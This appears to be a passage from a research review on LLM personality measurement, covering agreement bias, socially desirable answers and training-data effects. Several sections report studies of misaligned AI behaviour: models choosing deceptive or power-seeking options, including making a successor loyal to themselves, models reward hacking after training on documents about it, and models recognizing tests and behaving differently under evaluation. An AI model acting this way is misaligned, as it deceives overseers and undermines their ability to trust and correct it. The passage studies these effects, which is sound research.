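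Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. One option was misaligned, meaning that the AI deceives people, seeks power or otherwise works against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For 2,671 scenarios, drawn from articles and similar sources, the synthetic documents described closely related situations. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

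| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without | With matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to new scenarios and mostly survived post-training. The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect that did not extend to new scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option less often than the model with ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI only at the very end of base-model training, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 74%, or 68% on scenarios without matching documents, and stayed above that of the model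 with ordinary text after post-training. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

The experiment shows that text about AI can influence what a model chooses when it answers as an AI, but it didn't test the effect of published questionnaire scores. The synthetic documents gave thousands of worked examples of what an AI does in a situation much like the one in the question, whereas a paper that reports an agreeableness score of 4.2 gives none. Published scores must also make up far less than 1% of any training corpus.

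In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report giving the models TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the three dark-triad traits. Each question presents a situation, such as a user asking whether to ruin a rival's business, and offers two responses typical of a high level of the trait and two typical of a low level. On the Big Five, the base models barely differed. The model trained on filtered text stayed closer to random guessing, which they interpret as a sign that it had little idea of how an AI behaves.

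The dark-triad scores differed more. According to the appendix text, the documents about aligned AI lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but according to the chart caption, the lowest scores came from a model trained on filtered text and documents about misaligned AI, so this result is hard to interpret. Post-training removed most of the effects on personality. Tice and colleagues conclude that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect. The documents were about safety, so documents about sociability or tidiness might still have changed the Big Five scores.

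In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that resembled published findings in that they described a named model's tendency without demonstrating it. One set portrayed Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other as never doing it. In the most capable model tested, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Two of the smaller models did not follow this pattern. The effects were much weaker after realistic post-training, and Hu and colleagues expect a full production pipeline to reduce them further. They call the work preliminary, and each set was large, at roughly 90 to 150 million tokens.

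Published research on one model has also affected a later one by accident. Anthropic describes the case in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. The pre-training text included about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which an earlier Claude model was told, as part of a fictional setup, that Anthropic was working with a chicken producer called Jones Foods. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes reproduced this fiction. When asked "How are you?" in the format of the experiment, it reminded itself to put the interests of Jones Foods first.

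Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the transcripts influenced Opus 4's behavior more broadly, and additional training removed most of the problem. But the company concluded that it could no longer rely on evaluations related to that experiment for this model. This case confirms that results about one model can enter its successors' training data and change their output, although 150,000 transcripts in a distinctive format are a much stronger influence than a table of average scores.

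### Similar training as an explanation

Later models might resemble earlier ones simply because developers train them in similar ways. If every developer rewards helpful and polite answers, every new model will be agreeable, whether or not its training text mentions ChatGPT's personality. *The Personality Illusion* found that post-trained models tend to score higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism than base models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-descriptions mostly describe AI assistants in general, which fits either explanation, similar training methods or training text about earlier models.

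Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, compared two families of open models on statements about consciousness rather than personality. Pythia was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's training text included them. Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, the OLMo 2 base model mostly hadn't picked up the way chatbots talk about themselves. At the end of pre-training, it assigned "feelings" a probability of 0.1% as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, the probability was 25%.

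The training data explain the jump. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pre-training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations. The base model had learned something about chatbots in pre-training, because it could write a story in which one talks about itself, but it rarely wrote as a chatbot outside fiction.

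Post-training is therefore the better-supported explanation for the similar profiles of current assistants, because it demonstrably shifts trait scores and no one has shown that published scores do. The question is not settled, since Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and larger models may draw more on their training text. Post-training and published scores could also both contribute. Later models may also imitate conversations with earlier assistants, which would make their profiles similar even if no scores had been published.

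### Designs that could separate the explanations

No published study appears to have added invented questionnaire results to a model's training text, or to have compared models with training cut-offs before and after a profile was published, though either experiment would be feasible.

Researchers could test whether published results affect later models by planting results in the training data. They would train one copy of a base model on documents reporting that AI assistants score unusually high on extraversion, a second on documents reporting unusually low scores, and a third on documents about an unrelated subject. None of the documents would quote any items, to separate the effect from familiarity with the questionnaire. All three copies would then go through the same post-training and answer both the BFI-44 and new items. If published results matter, the scores should differ in the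 direction of the documents on both sets of items, but if post-training alone determines the profile, they should be about equal. Researchers could also observe the models in conversation to see whether any difference extends beyond their answers.

*Open Character Training* (2025) reports that researchers have changed an assistant's apparent beliefs with documents implying that AI assistants hold them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents to plant a single fact, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that planted facts take hold best when the documents state them directly and agree with one another. Real reports on models' personalities are fewer and less consistent, so they may be less effective. An experiment with 10,000 documents would show that the effect is possible, and repeating it with ten or a hundred would indicate whether it is likely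 in practice.

Comparing models with different training cut-offs takes less work, because the models already exist, but the cut-off dates are unreliable. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cut-off of April 2024 according to Anthropic, September 2022 according to the model, and September 2023 and March 2024 according to the paper's own tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that some developers state no date and that others use newer text in post-training than in pre-training. Models from before and after a publication also differ in many other ways. Researchers could partly correct for this by checking whether scores changed more on the traits that the publication covered than on other traits.

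The models that Tice and colleagues released allow a quicker test. Researchers could give the BFI-44 to the post-trained versions of two models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text with most AI discussion removed. They would first have to check that the ordinary text contains reports of chatbots' scores and that the filter removed them. If so, and the two profiles still match, these models can produce the usual profile without training on published results.

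## Agreement bias and the preference for "yes" or "no"

Training text about questionnaires can change a model's answers, and so may agreement bias, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists call this tendency acquiescence. They have long worried about such answer styles, which Lee Cronbach wrote about in 1950 under the older term "response sets". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports that the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated agreement bias in people at around 10%.

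Other habits can look like agreement bias on an ordinary questionnaire. A preference for the word "yes" produces the same answers as agreement bias when "yes" means agreement, but agreement bias leads to "no" when the question is "Do you disagree that ...?" Similarly, a preference for high numbers looks like agreement bias when 5 stands for "strongly agree". The researcher can distinguish them by reversing the scale so that 1 stands for "strongly agree", because agreement bias then produces low numbers.

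The formula from Meyer and colleagues combines these habits in a single term, b, the tendency to give high or low answers. This tendency need not involve agreement. *Machine individuality* (2026) reports that models differed in how high or low they tended to rate words for qualities such as morality and arousal, even though a single word contains no claim to agree with.

Sycophancy is agreement with an opinion that a particular user has shown, and a questionnaire item like "Start conversations" doesn't show one. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured sycophancy in 106 models with 20 decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models answered a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Parikh asked about both options in every decision, so a constant preference for "yes" cancels out.

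In five of six model families, the leading question raised agreement or had no effect in the oldest models but lowered agreement in the newest. The effect went from +4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no", so it was partly a tendency to answer "yes".

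Newer models still defer to users, however. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The trend across generations also disappeared when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" A change in sycophancy measured with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model's agreement with questionnaire items has changed.

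### How balanced keying works

Model B, which answered 4 to every item, showed that a push toward high answers cancels out on a balanced scale. On an unbalanced one, it can look like a change in the trait. Suppose a later version of a model has the same disposition as the earlier one, but all its raw answers are 0.5 higher. Its forward items gain 0.5 and its reverse-keyed items lose 0.5 after rescoring. On a scale with F forward and R reverse-keyed items, the average changes by

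0.5 × (F − R) / (F + R)

With five forward and five reverse-keyed items, the score stays the same. With eight forward and two reverse-keyed items, it rises by 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.3, although the disposition hasn't changed. The same push affects scales within one questionnaire differently, as three scales from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire show.

| Scale | Forward items | Reverse-keyed items | Change in score |
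|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (IPIP) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreeableness (IPIP) | 6 | 4 | +0.1 |
| Emotional stability (IPIP) | 2 | 8 | −0.3 |
| Example above | 8 | 2 | +0.3 |
| Scale without reverse-keyed items | 10 | 0 | +0.5 |

On the IPIP questionnaire, the later model would appear slightly more agreeable and clearly less emotionally stable. A reader could easily mistake this for a change of character. The table also helps rule out some explanations. Cadei and Internò found that newer models score higher on agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, which means higher emotional stability. A uniform shift toward "yes" or "no" would move agreeableness and emotional stability in opposite directions on this questionnaire, so it could not produce that pattern.

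### Models that agree with opposites

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave the same IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. The models often agreed both with an item and with its opposite, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

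To measure agreement bias, Sühr and colleagues rescored the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed items. A respondent without this bias should score about 0, while one who always answers 5 scores 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not significantly different from them. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, a significant difference.

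This measure is twice the push b, because the push raises one average and lowers the other. The push was therefore 0.75 points per answer for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 for GPT-4. If the two models had identical dispositions and the push was the same for every item, GPT-4 would score 0.45 × 6/10 = 0.27 points higher on emotional stability only because it agreed less.

Some of the measured bias, though, may come from the mix of items rather than a habit of agreeing. The measure pools all five traits, and emotional stability contributes eight reverse-keyed items but only two forward ones. A model that scored low on emotional stability and high on the other traits would therefore appear to have some agreement bias even if it had none.

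Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested language models for agreement bias on opinion survey questions in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They took 176 questions with two options and reworded each to suggest the first option. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now ...?" They then sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models, all variants of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5.

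The main result was that models do not generally share human response biases, but most of them did shift in the human direction on agreement bias. Six models chose the suggested option significantly more often, by between 2 and 19 percentage points. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model chose it 12 points less often, and the other two models hardly changed.

It is hard to say how much of this effect came from agreement bias. Misspelling the questions also changed the answers, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it changed them more than the rewording did. "Wouldn't you agree" hints at the questioner's opinion, so the rewording may have measured sycophancy as well. Braun adds that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers to negative questions like this one.

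### A bias toward "no"

Braun ran a larger test with clearer wording, covering five models and nine classification tasks (seven in English, one in German and one in Polish). Each of the 7,595 questions had five versions. For a contract clause, the neutral version asked for the clause's type and offered "Valid" or "Void". The other four asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree ...?" and "Do you disagree ...?". Models with agreement bias should have endorsed the first option ("Valid") more often when the question asked them to agree with it.

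In English, the opposite happened. The table shows percentages of each model's answers to the 3,394 English questions, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | Neutral: second option | "Is ...?": no | "Do you agree ...?": no | "Don't you agree ...?": no | "Do you disagree ...?": no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 33 | 25 | 41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 58 | 51 | 22 |
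| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 25 | 20 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 62 | 58 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 58 | 53 | 43 |

In the first three yes/no versions, every model said "no" more often than it had chosen the second option in the neutral version. With "Do you disagree ...?", four of the five models did the same. Braun concludes that the models are biased toward answering "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

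The last column does not support this conclusion. "No, I don't disagree that this clause is valid" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. A consistent model would therefore say "no" as often as it chose the first option in the neutral version, which was 52% to 88% of the time. All five models said "no" less often than that. Across the "agree" and "disagree" versions together, a consistent model would say "no" exactly half the time, and these models did so 35% to 51% of the time. The counts fit a tendency to reject the statement in the question, or difficulty with the word "disagree", better than a preference for the word "no".

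The neutral version may also have been biased. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether contract clauses capped a party's liability. It answered "Cap" for all but 5 of 1,246 clauses, although half had no cap. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%, so many of its additional "no" answers were corrections. Parikh also points out that Braun asked about only one of the two options, never whether the clause was void, so the design cannot separate agreement from a preference for a particular word.

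No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish. In German, the plain yes/no question made Mistral choose the second option more than three times as often, but made GPT-4o choose it 24% less often. Each of these languages had only one task, so the task could explain the difference from English.

All of the material came from legal documents, and the questions had correct answers. Answering habits may have more influence on responses to attitude questions, which have no correct answers.

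### Tests on newer models

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and first estimated each model's view from ratings, without any yes/no questions. The form of the question made little difference to the answer when a model clearly favored one course of action, but often determined it when the model was nearly undecided. A model is probably closer to undecided about whether it is "the life of the party" than about whether a sentence contains a definition.

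Huang also separated a preference for the word "yes" or "no" from a preference for the verdict it expresses. Each model answered whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, sometimes with "yes" and "no" and sometimes with neutral labels such as A and B. The design also varied the order of the options, which can also affect answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a preference of 0.70 for the word "no", but almost no preference for the affirmative or negative verdict when letters replaced the words.

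GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, had almost no preference for either word, but with neutral labels it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing. This is the study's closest result to agreement bias as psychologists use the term. A yes/no test that only swapped "approve" for "oppose" would have missed it, perhaps because a pull toward the word "no" cancelled out the pull toward the affirmative verdict.

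Reasoning removed about three quarters of the overall yes/no bias in Sonnet 4.5 and halved Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict. A researcher who tests an old model without reasoning and a new one with it may therefore be comparing two answer styles.

The direction of the bias can vary even within a model family. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models logic questions and scored each model's bias as its accuracy where "yes" was correct minus its accuracy where "no" was correct. Scores range from 1 for a model that always answers "yes" to −1 for one that always answers "no". The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.84, the 4-billion-parameter version −0.57, the 8-billion version 0.28 and the 14-billion version −0.39. Among newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly toward "yes" (0.10),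 while Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.34) leaned toward "no".

For personality questionnaires, the best recent evidence comes from Meyer and colleagues. For each trait, they correlated the raw averages of the forward and reverse-keyed items across their 56 models. The correlation ρ is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in their push toward high or low answers. The share of the differences due to the push is

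(1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, the preference for "yes" or "no" accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. For neuroticism, it accounted for 9% of the differences among about 21,000 people (ρ = −0.82) and 84% of those among the models (ρ = +0.68).

These large shares come from a group of mostly small, open-weight models. The ten proprietary models showed weaker positive correlations, and their average push across the personality and risk measures was about half as large (0.23, against 0.48 for the open-weight models). The push may therefore explain less of the difference between two recent versions of GPT or Claude than these percentages suggest. Some models also leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones. This counts against the suggestion by Sühr and colleagues that models agree because human raters reward agreement in post-training,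 at least as a general explanation.

### Limits of balanced keying

Balanced keying removes a uniform agreement bias from the average of a scale but not from the answers to single items, so results reported statement by statement are still biased. For example, a model that is neutral on a political statement but has an agreement bias of 0.5 points answers 3.5 on average instead of 3, and appears to lean toward agreement.

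The push also remains in the correlations between items. Suppose respondents vary in the trait by σθ² and in the push by σb². After rescoring, and leaving out noise, the covariance of two items for the same trait is

σθ² + σb² if they have the same keying, and σθ² − σb² if they have opposite keying.

For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found shares of 0.16 for the trait and 0.84 for the push, which make these values 1 and −0.68. Two items that measure the same trait would seem to measure opposite traits. Factor analysis, which groups items by how their answers vary together, may then group them by keying instead of by trait.

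Sühr and colleagues ran such analyses on a second questionnaire, the BFI-2, which three language models answered in the roles of 100 invented people. The models' answers did not produce the five traits found in human answers, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. Adding a factor for agreement to the statistical model improves its fit to human data, but the calculation failed to converge with the language models' answers.

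Even the average is safe only if the push affects all items equally, which it can't do near the ends of the rating scale. Take a very extraverted model that averages 4.8 on forward items and 1.2 on reverse-keyed ones, for a score of 4.8. A push of 0.5 can raise the forward average only to 5, but it raises the reverse-keyed average to 1.7, which becomes 4.3 after rescoring. The score falls to 4.65 on a perfectly balanced scale. Language models often score near the top on socially desirable traits, so this may be common. (Reverse keying is only a partial check on desirable answers themselves.)

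Finally, a model may misread a negated item. Three of the ten extraversion items that Model A answered earlier contain "don't": "Don't mind being the center of attention", "Don't talk a lot" and "Don't like to draw attention to myself". If Model A overlooked the word each time, its answers of 4, 2 and 2 would become 2, 4 and 4, and its score would fall from 4.0 to 3.4. A later version that read the items correctly would appear 0.6 points more extraverted.

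Recent models still have trouble with some negations. Hasan and colleagues compared questions that began "Is it incorrect that ...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79% of the first group right and 18% of the second, and Opus 4.7 got 78% and 21%. People often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to ask for confirmation, so the models may have been following ordinary usage. Questionnaire statements don't have this ambiguity. Negation also does not seem to explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, whose correlations changed by at most 0.08 when they left out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation.

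Researchers who compare model generations can guard against many of these problems by reporting the raw averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. If both averages rise in a new version, its answer style has probably changed.

Researchers can also avoid asking for agreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, supplements its agree/disagree items with open-ended questions for this reason. Huang had models state their decisions on the moral dilemmas in their own words and used two other models to classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and the resulting views closely matched those from the rating scales.

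## Socially desirable answers

Balanced keying does not detect answers chosen to make the respondent look good, because they follow the keying just as learned answers do. Psychologists call choosing such answers socially desirable responding. In the formula from Meyer and colleagues, it changes the trait level θ by some amount d instead of adding to the push b:

answer = m + k(θ + d − m) + b + ε

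Scoring then returns θ + d. Model A's extraversion score of 4.0 could reflect a trait level of 4.0 with no flattery, or a level of 3.4 with 0.6 points of flattery. If d grows between two generations, the score changes although the disposition has not. (For neuroticism d is negative, because people prefer a low score.)

### Managing impressions and believing them

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished two forms of socially desirable responding. According to *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, impression management is a deliberate performance for others, while self-deceptive enhancement is an inflated self-view that the respondent sincerely holds. Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has a scale for each. Desirable answers are especially worrying when respondents have something to gain or lose, and *Examining a Dutch short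 form of The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* gives job selection and forensic assessment as examples.

Scales of impression management ask about conduct that is admirable but unlikely. Typical items are "I never swear" and "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening". Someone who claims many such virtues is either embellishing or unusually well behaved. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa argued in the 1980s that desirability scales partly measure real traits, and later research has tended to support them. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, which quotes both items, reports that these scales often fail to detect faking and partly or mostly measure personality. *Impression management in daily life* examines whether a high score indicates real self-control in dealings with other people.

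The objection is even stronger for language models. "I never swear" is implausible for most people but close to the truth for a chatbot trained to avoid swearing. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), GPT scored high on impression management and low on self-deception on Paulhus's inventory, relative to the average for men. The paper suggests that OpenAI's efforts to keep GPT "safe" may explain the first result. If so, the high score may fairly describe how GPT behaves.

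Impression management can still apply to a model in a limited sense, because we can test whether its answers depend on the audience without knowing whether it intends anything. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models statements from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, an older measure of social desirability, in an anonymous and a public setting. On their scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the setting made no difference, GPT-4o scored 0.09, so announcing an audience had little effect on it. By comparison, it scored 0.60 on anchoring, the tendency to drift toward a number mentioned earlier.

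Self-deception is harder to apply to language models because it requires a belief about oneself. The observable part still applies, since a model could describe itself more favorably than it behaves to every audience. Detecting this requires measuring behavior as well as giving a questionnaire. Paulhus's distinction also doesn't cover the case where a developer trains a model to give flattering answers about itself.

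### One item or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. They used a 100-item IPIP Big Five questionnaire with a 1 to 5 answer scale, and put between 1 and 20 items in each prompt. Every prompt started a new session, so the model never saw items from earlier prompts. The table shows GPT-4's average scores.

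| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 | +0.96 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 | +0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 | +0.77 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 | −0.85 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 | +0.73 |

All five traits moved in the direction people generally prefer. The average change was 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

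Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to the models recognizing that they are taking a personality test. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single items shifted about as much as they did with five items per prompt. This rules out the alternative explanation that a model's earlier answers in a batch influence its later ones, since a single item has no earlier answers.

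The shift was about the same with paraphrased items, with items in random order and at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The paraphrase result is evidence against the model having only memorized the original wording, because it should then have shifted less on new wording. The result is little evidence against broader familiarity, because a paraphrased item still looks like part of a personality test and the model can still know which end of each trait people prefer.

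Salecha and colleagues also tested whether agreement bias could explain the shift. They used one version of the questionnaire in which all items were positively coded and another in which all were reverse-coded using negations. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points in the first version and 0.37 in the second, so they conclude that agreement bias cannot explain the whole shift. It may explain very little of it. If agreement bias caused the difference between these versions, the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between the two, but its shift was about 0.8. The negations are a likelier cause of the difference, since models misread some of them.

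### The shift in successive models

To compare models, Salecha and colleagues used the difference between 1 and 10 items per prompt, averaged over the five traits.

| Model | Average change in human standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 0.22 |
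| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The newer model shifted more in both families with successive generations. Size could explain the difference between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which belong to the same generation, but not the difference between the two Llama models, which both have 70 billion parameters. The smallest values are less certain because the averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation adds to them.

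These differences are large enough to look like a change in personality. Suppose GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both score 3.3 on conscientiousness when they receive one item at a time, and each shifts by its average amount when it receives ten. GPT-3.5 would then score 3.64 and GPT-4 would score 4.01, an apparent gain of 0.37 points. The same calculation gives 0.55 points for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Both figures exceed the yearly rise of roughly 0.3 points that Cadei and Internò found for conscientiousness.

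Using the same number of items per prompt for both models would not prevent this, as the example shows. Running the questionnaire twice, once with one item per prompt and once with ten or more, would at least reveal it. If two generations differ only in the longer prompts, the newer one has probably changed how it reacts to a questionnaire.

### Flattery or decisiveness

GPT-4's shift may have less to do with a bias toward desirable answers than Salecha and colleagues suggest. With one item per prompt, most of its scores were close to 3, the middle of the scale, and extraversion was exactly 3.00. A model can get this score by answering 3 to every item, a natural response for an assistant given a single statement about parties. With twenty such statements in the prompt, it may start to use the rest of the scale. If its answers already leaned toward the sociable and calm side, its scores would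 then move toward the desirable ends without any increase in that bias.

The simplest version of this explanation, that additional items stretch all answers away from the midpoint of 3 by the same factor, does not fit the data. The distance from the midpoint grew by a factor of 2.2 for agreeableness (from 0.64 to 1.41) and 4.8 for conscientiousness (from 0.25 to 1.20). Extraversion started at the midpoint, so stretching could not have moved it, but it moved by 0.73.

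A more flexible version does fit. GPT-4 may have given a neutral 3 to most isolated extraversion items but to fewer agreeableness items. This is plausible because items about politeness apply to a chatbot more readily than items about parties. The explicit instruction doesn't settle the matter either, because telling a model that it is taking a personality survey could also make it give a non-neutral answer.

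Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using items with no socially desirable answer, such as a preference for mornings over evenings. If longer prompts make a model more decisive, its answers to these items should also move away from the midpoint. If longer prompts make it describe itself more favorably, only its answers to items with a desirable answer should move. It would also help to count how often a model answers 3, the midpoint, at each prompt length, which requires no new tests if researchers have kept the raw answers.

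### Later tests

The newest models in the Salecha study date from early 2024, but newer work supports parts of its findings using different tests. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compared how nine models answered when told to be honest and when told to make a good impression. The instructions strongly affected ratings but had much less effect when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements. Models can therefore identify which answers look good and give them on request, much as they could hit a requested trait score in the target-matching task. This comparison does not show whether they do so without being asked.

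In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini play 5,441 respondents to an American election survey. Compared with the real respondents, the models gave too many socially approved answers, such as favoring more government spending on health insurance for people who can't afford it. However, on every question that had a socially approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a political lean could produce the same result.

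Asking what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think reliably reduced the excess of socially desirable answers in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. Telling the models to be sincere had no systematic benefit, and reversing the questions had mixed effects. Most of the effects did not generalize beyond the ten questions in the study. The models were also playing other people, so the results may not apply to how they describe themselves.

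Neither study repeated the comparison of one item with ten or twenty, so neither shows how large that shift is in current models.

### Recognizing a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion does not necessarily change a model's answers. Anthropic's own figures, discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), count only cases where awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. Those cases made up 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the behavior changed, or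 in which direction.

Models do not necessarily behave better when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles they encountered during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

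If the same is true of questionnaires, socially desirable answering depends mainly on whether a model can tell which trait an item measures, and most published items make that obvious. Salecha and colleagues' prompt can't settle this, since the phrase "Big Five personality survey" reveals both that there is a test and what it measures. A follow-up could tell some models only that they are taking a test and others only which trait an item measures. Song and colleagues found earlier that models answer less consistently when the trait is less obvious, which suggests that knowing the trait would matter more.

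### The two-process theory

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, attribute models' flattering self-descriptions to two effects of post-training. In their account, "persona installation" gives the model a warm persona that enjoys things and finds meaning in them, while "attribution gating" discourages it from claiming distress, flaws or dangerous ambitions. They describe gating as socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepare the training data manage the impression on the model's behalf.

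To test the theory, Plisiecki and colleagues built an inventory with two scales of 24 items each, scored from 0 to 1. The permitted scale contains claims that post-training should encourage, such as "Even little things can make me happy". The gated scale contains claims it should discourage, such as "I am tense", "I tend to be lazy" and "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". They then compared 67 open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. Scores on the permitted scale rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average.

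Scores on the gated scale changed less uniformly after post-training, rising by 0.04 on average but with large movements in both directions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while the similar previous-generation Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Larger post-trained models tended to score lower (correlation −0.42), but size made little difference among base models (+0.11). Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may set stricter limits on their most capable models. They had not predicted this pattern and say that it needs confirmation on new models.

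Plisiecki and colleagues' evidence for suppression comes from asking models to answer both as themselves and as a typical human. In a separate group of 41 assistants, the quarter with the lowest gated scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 as themselves but at 0.47 as a human. The quarter with the highest scores hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. The researchers infer that the low scorers can produce claims of distress but withhold them when answering as themselves.

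An accurate respondent would show the same difference, though. A program has no heart, so it should deny the gated item "My heart pounds or races" about itself and affirm it more readily about a person. Low gated scores may therefore partly reflect more accurate self-description. This objection applies less to the permitted scale, because post-training also increases agreement with claims that seem false for a program, such as enjoying having lots of people around.

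Agreement bias may explain part of the rise in the permitted scale's score. Post-training raised agreement with the distress items and similar claims by 0.09 to 0.20, depending on the group of items, but it also seems to have raised agreement with the reverse-keyed ones, such as "I usually remain calm", by 0.22. Half the sum of the two changes, 0.155 to 0.21, estimates the increase in agreement bias. The permitted scale has 20 forward-keyed and 4 reverse-keyed items, so this increase would raise its score by 16/24 as much, or 0.10 to 0.14. Agreement bias could therefore account for up to 70% of the average rise of 0.20. This estimate is rough because it assumes the same increase for every item, but it suggests that persona installation is weaker than the raw scores imply.

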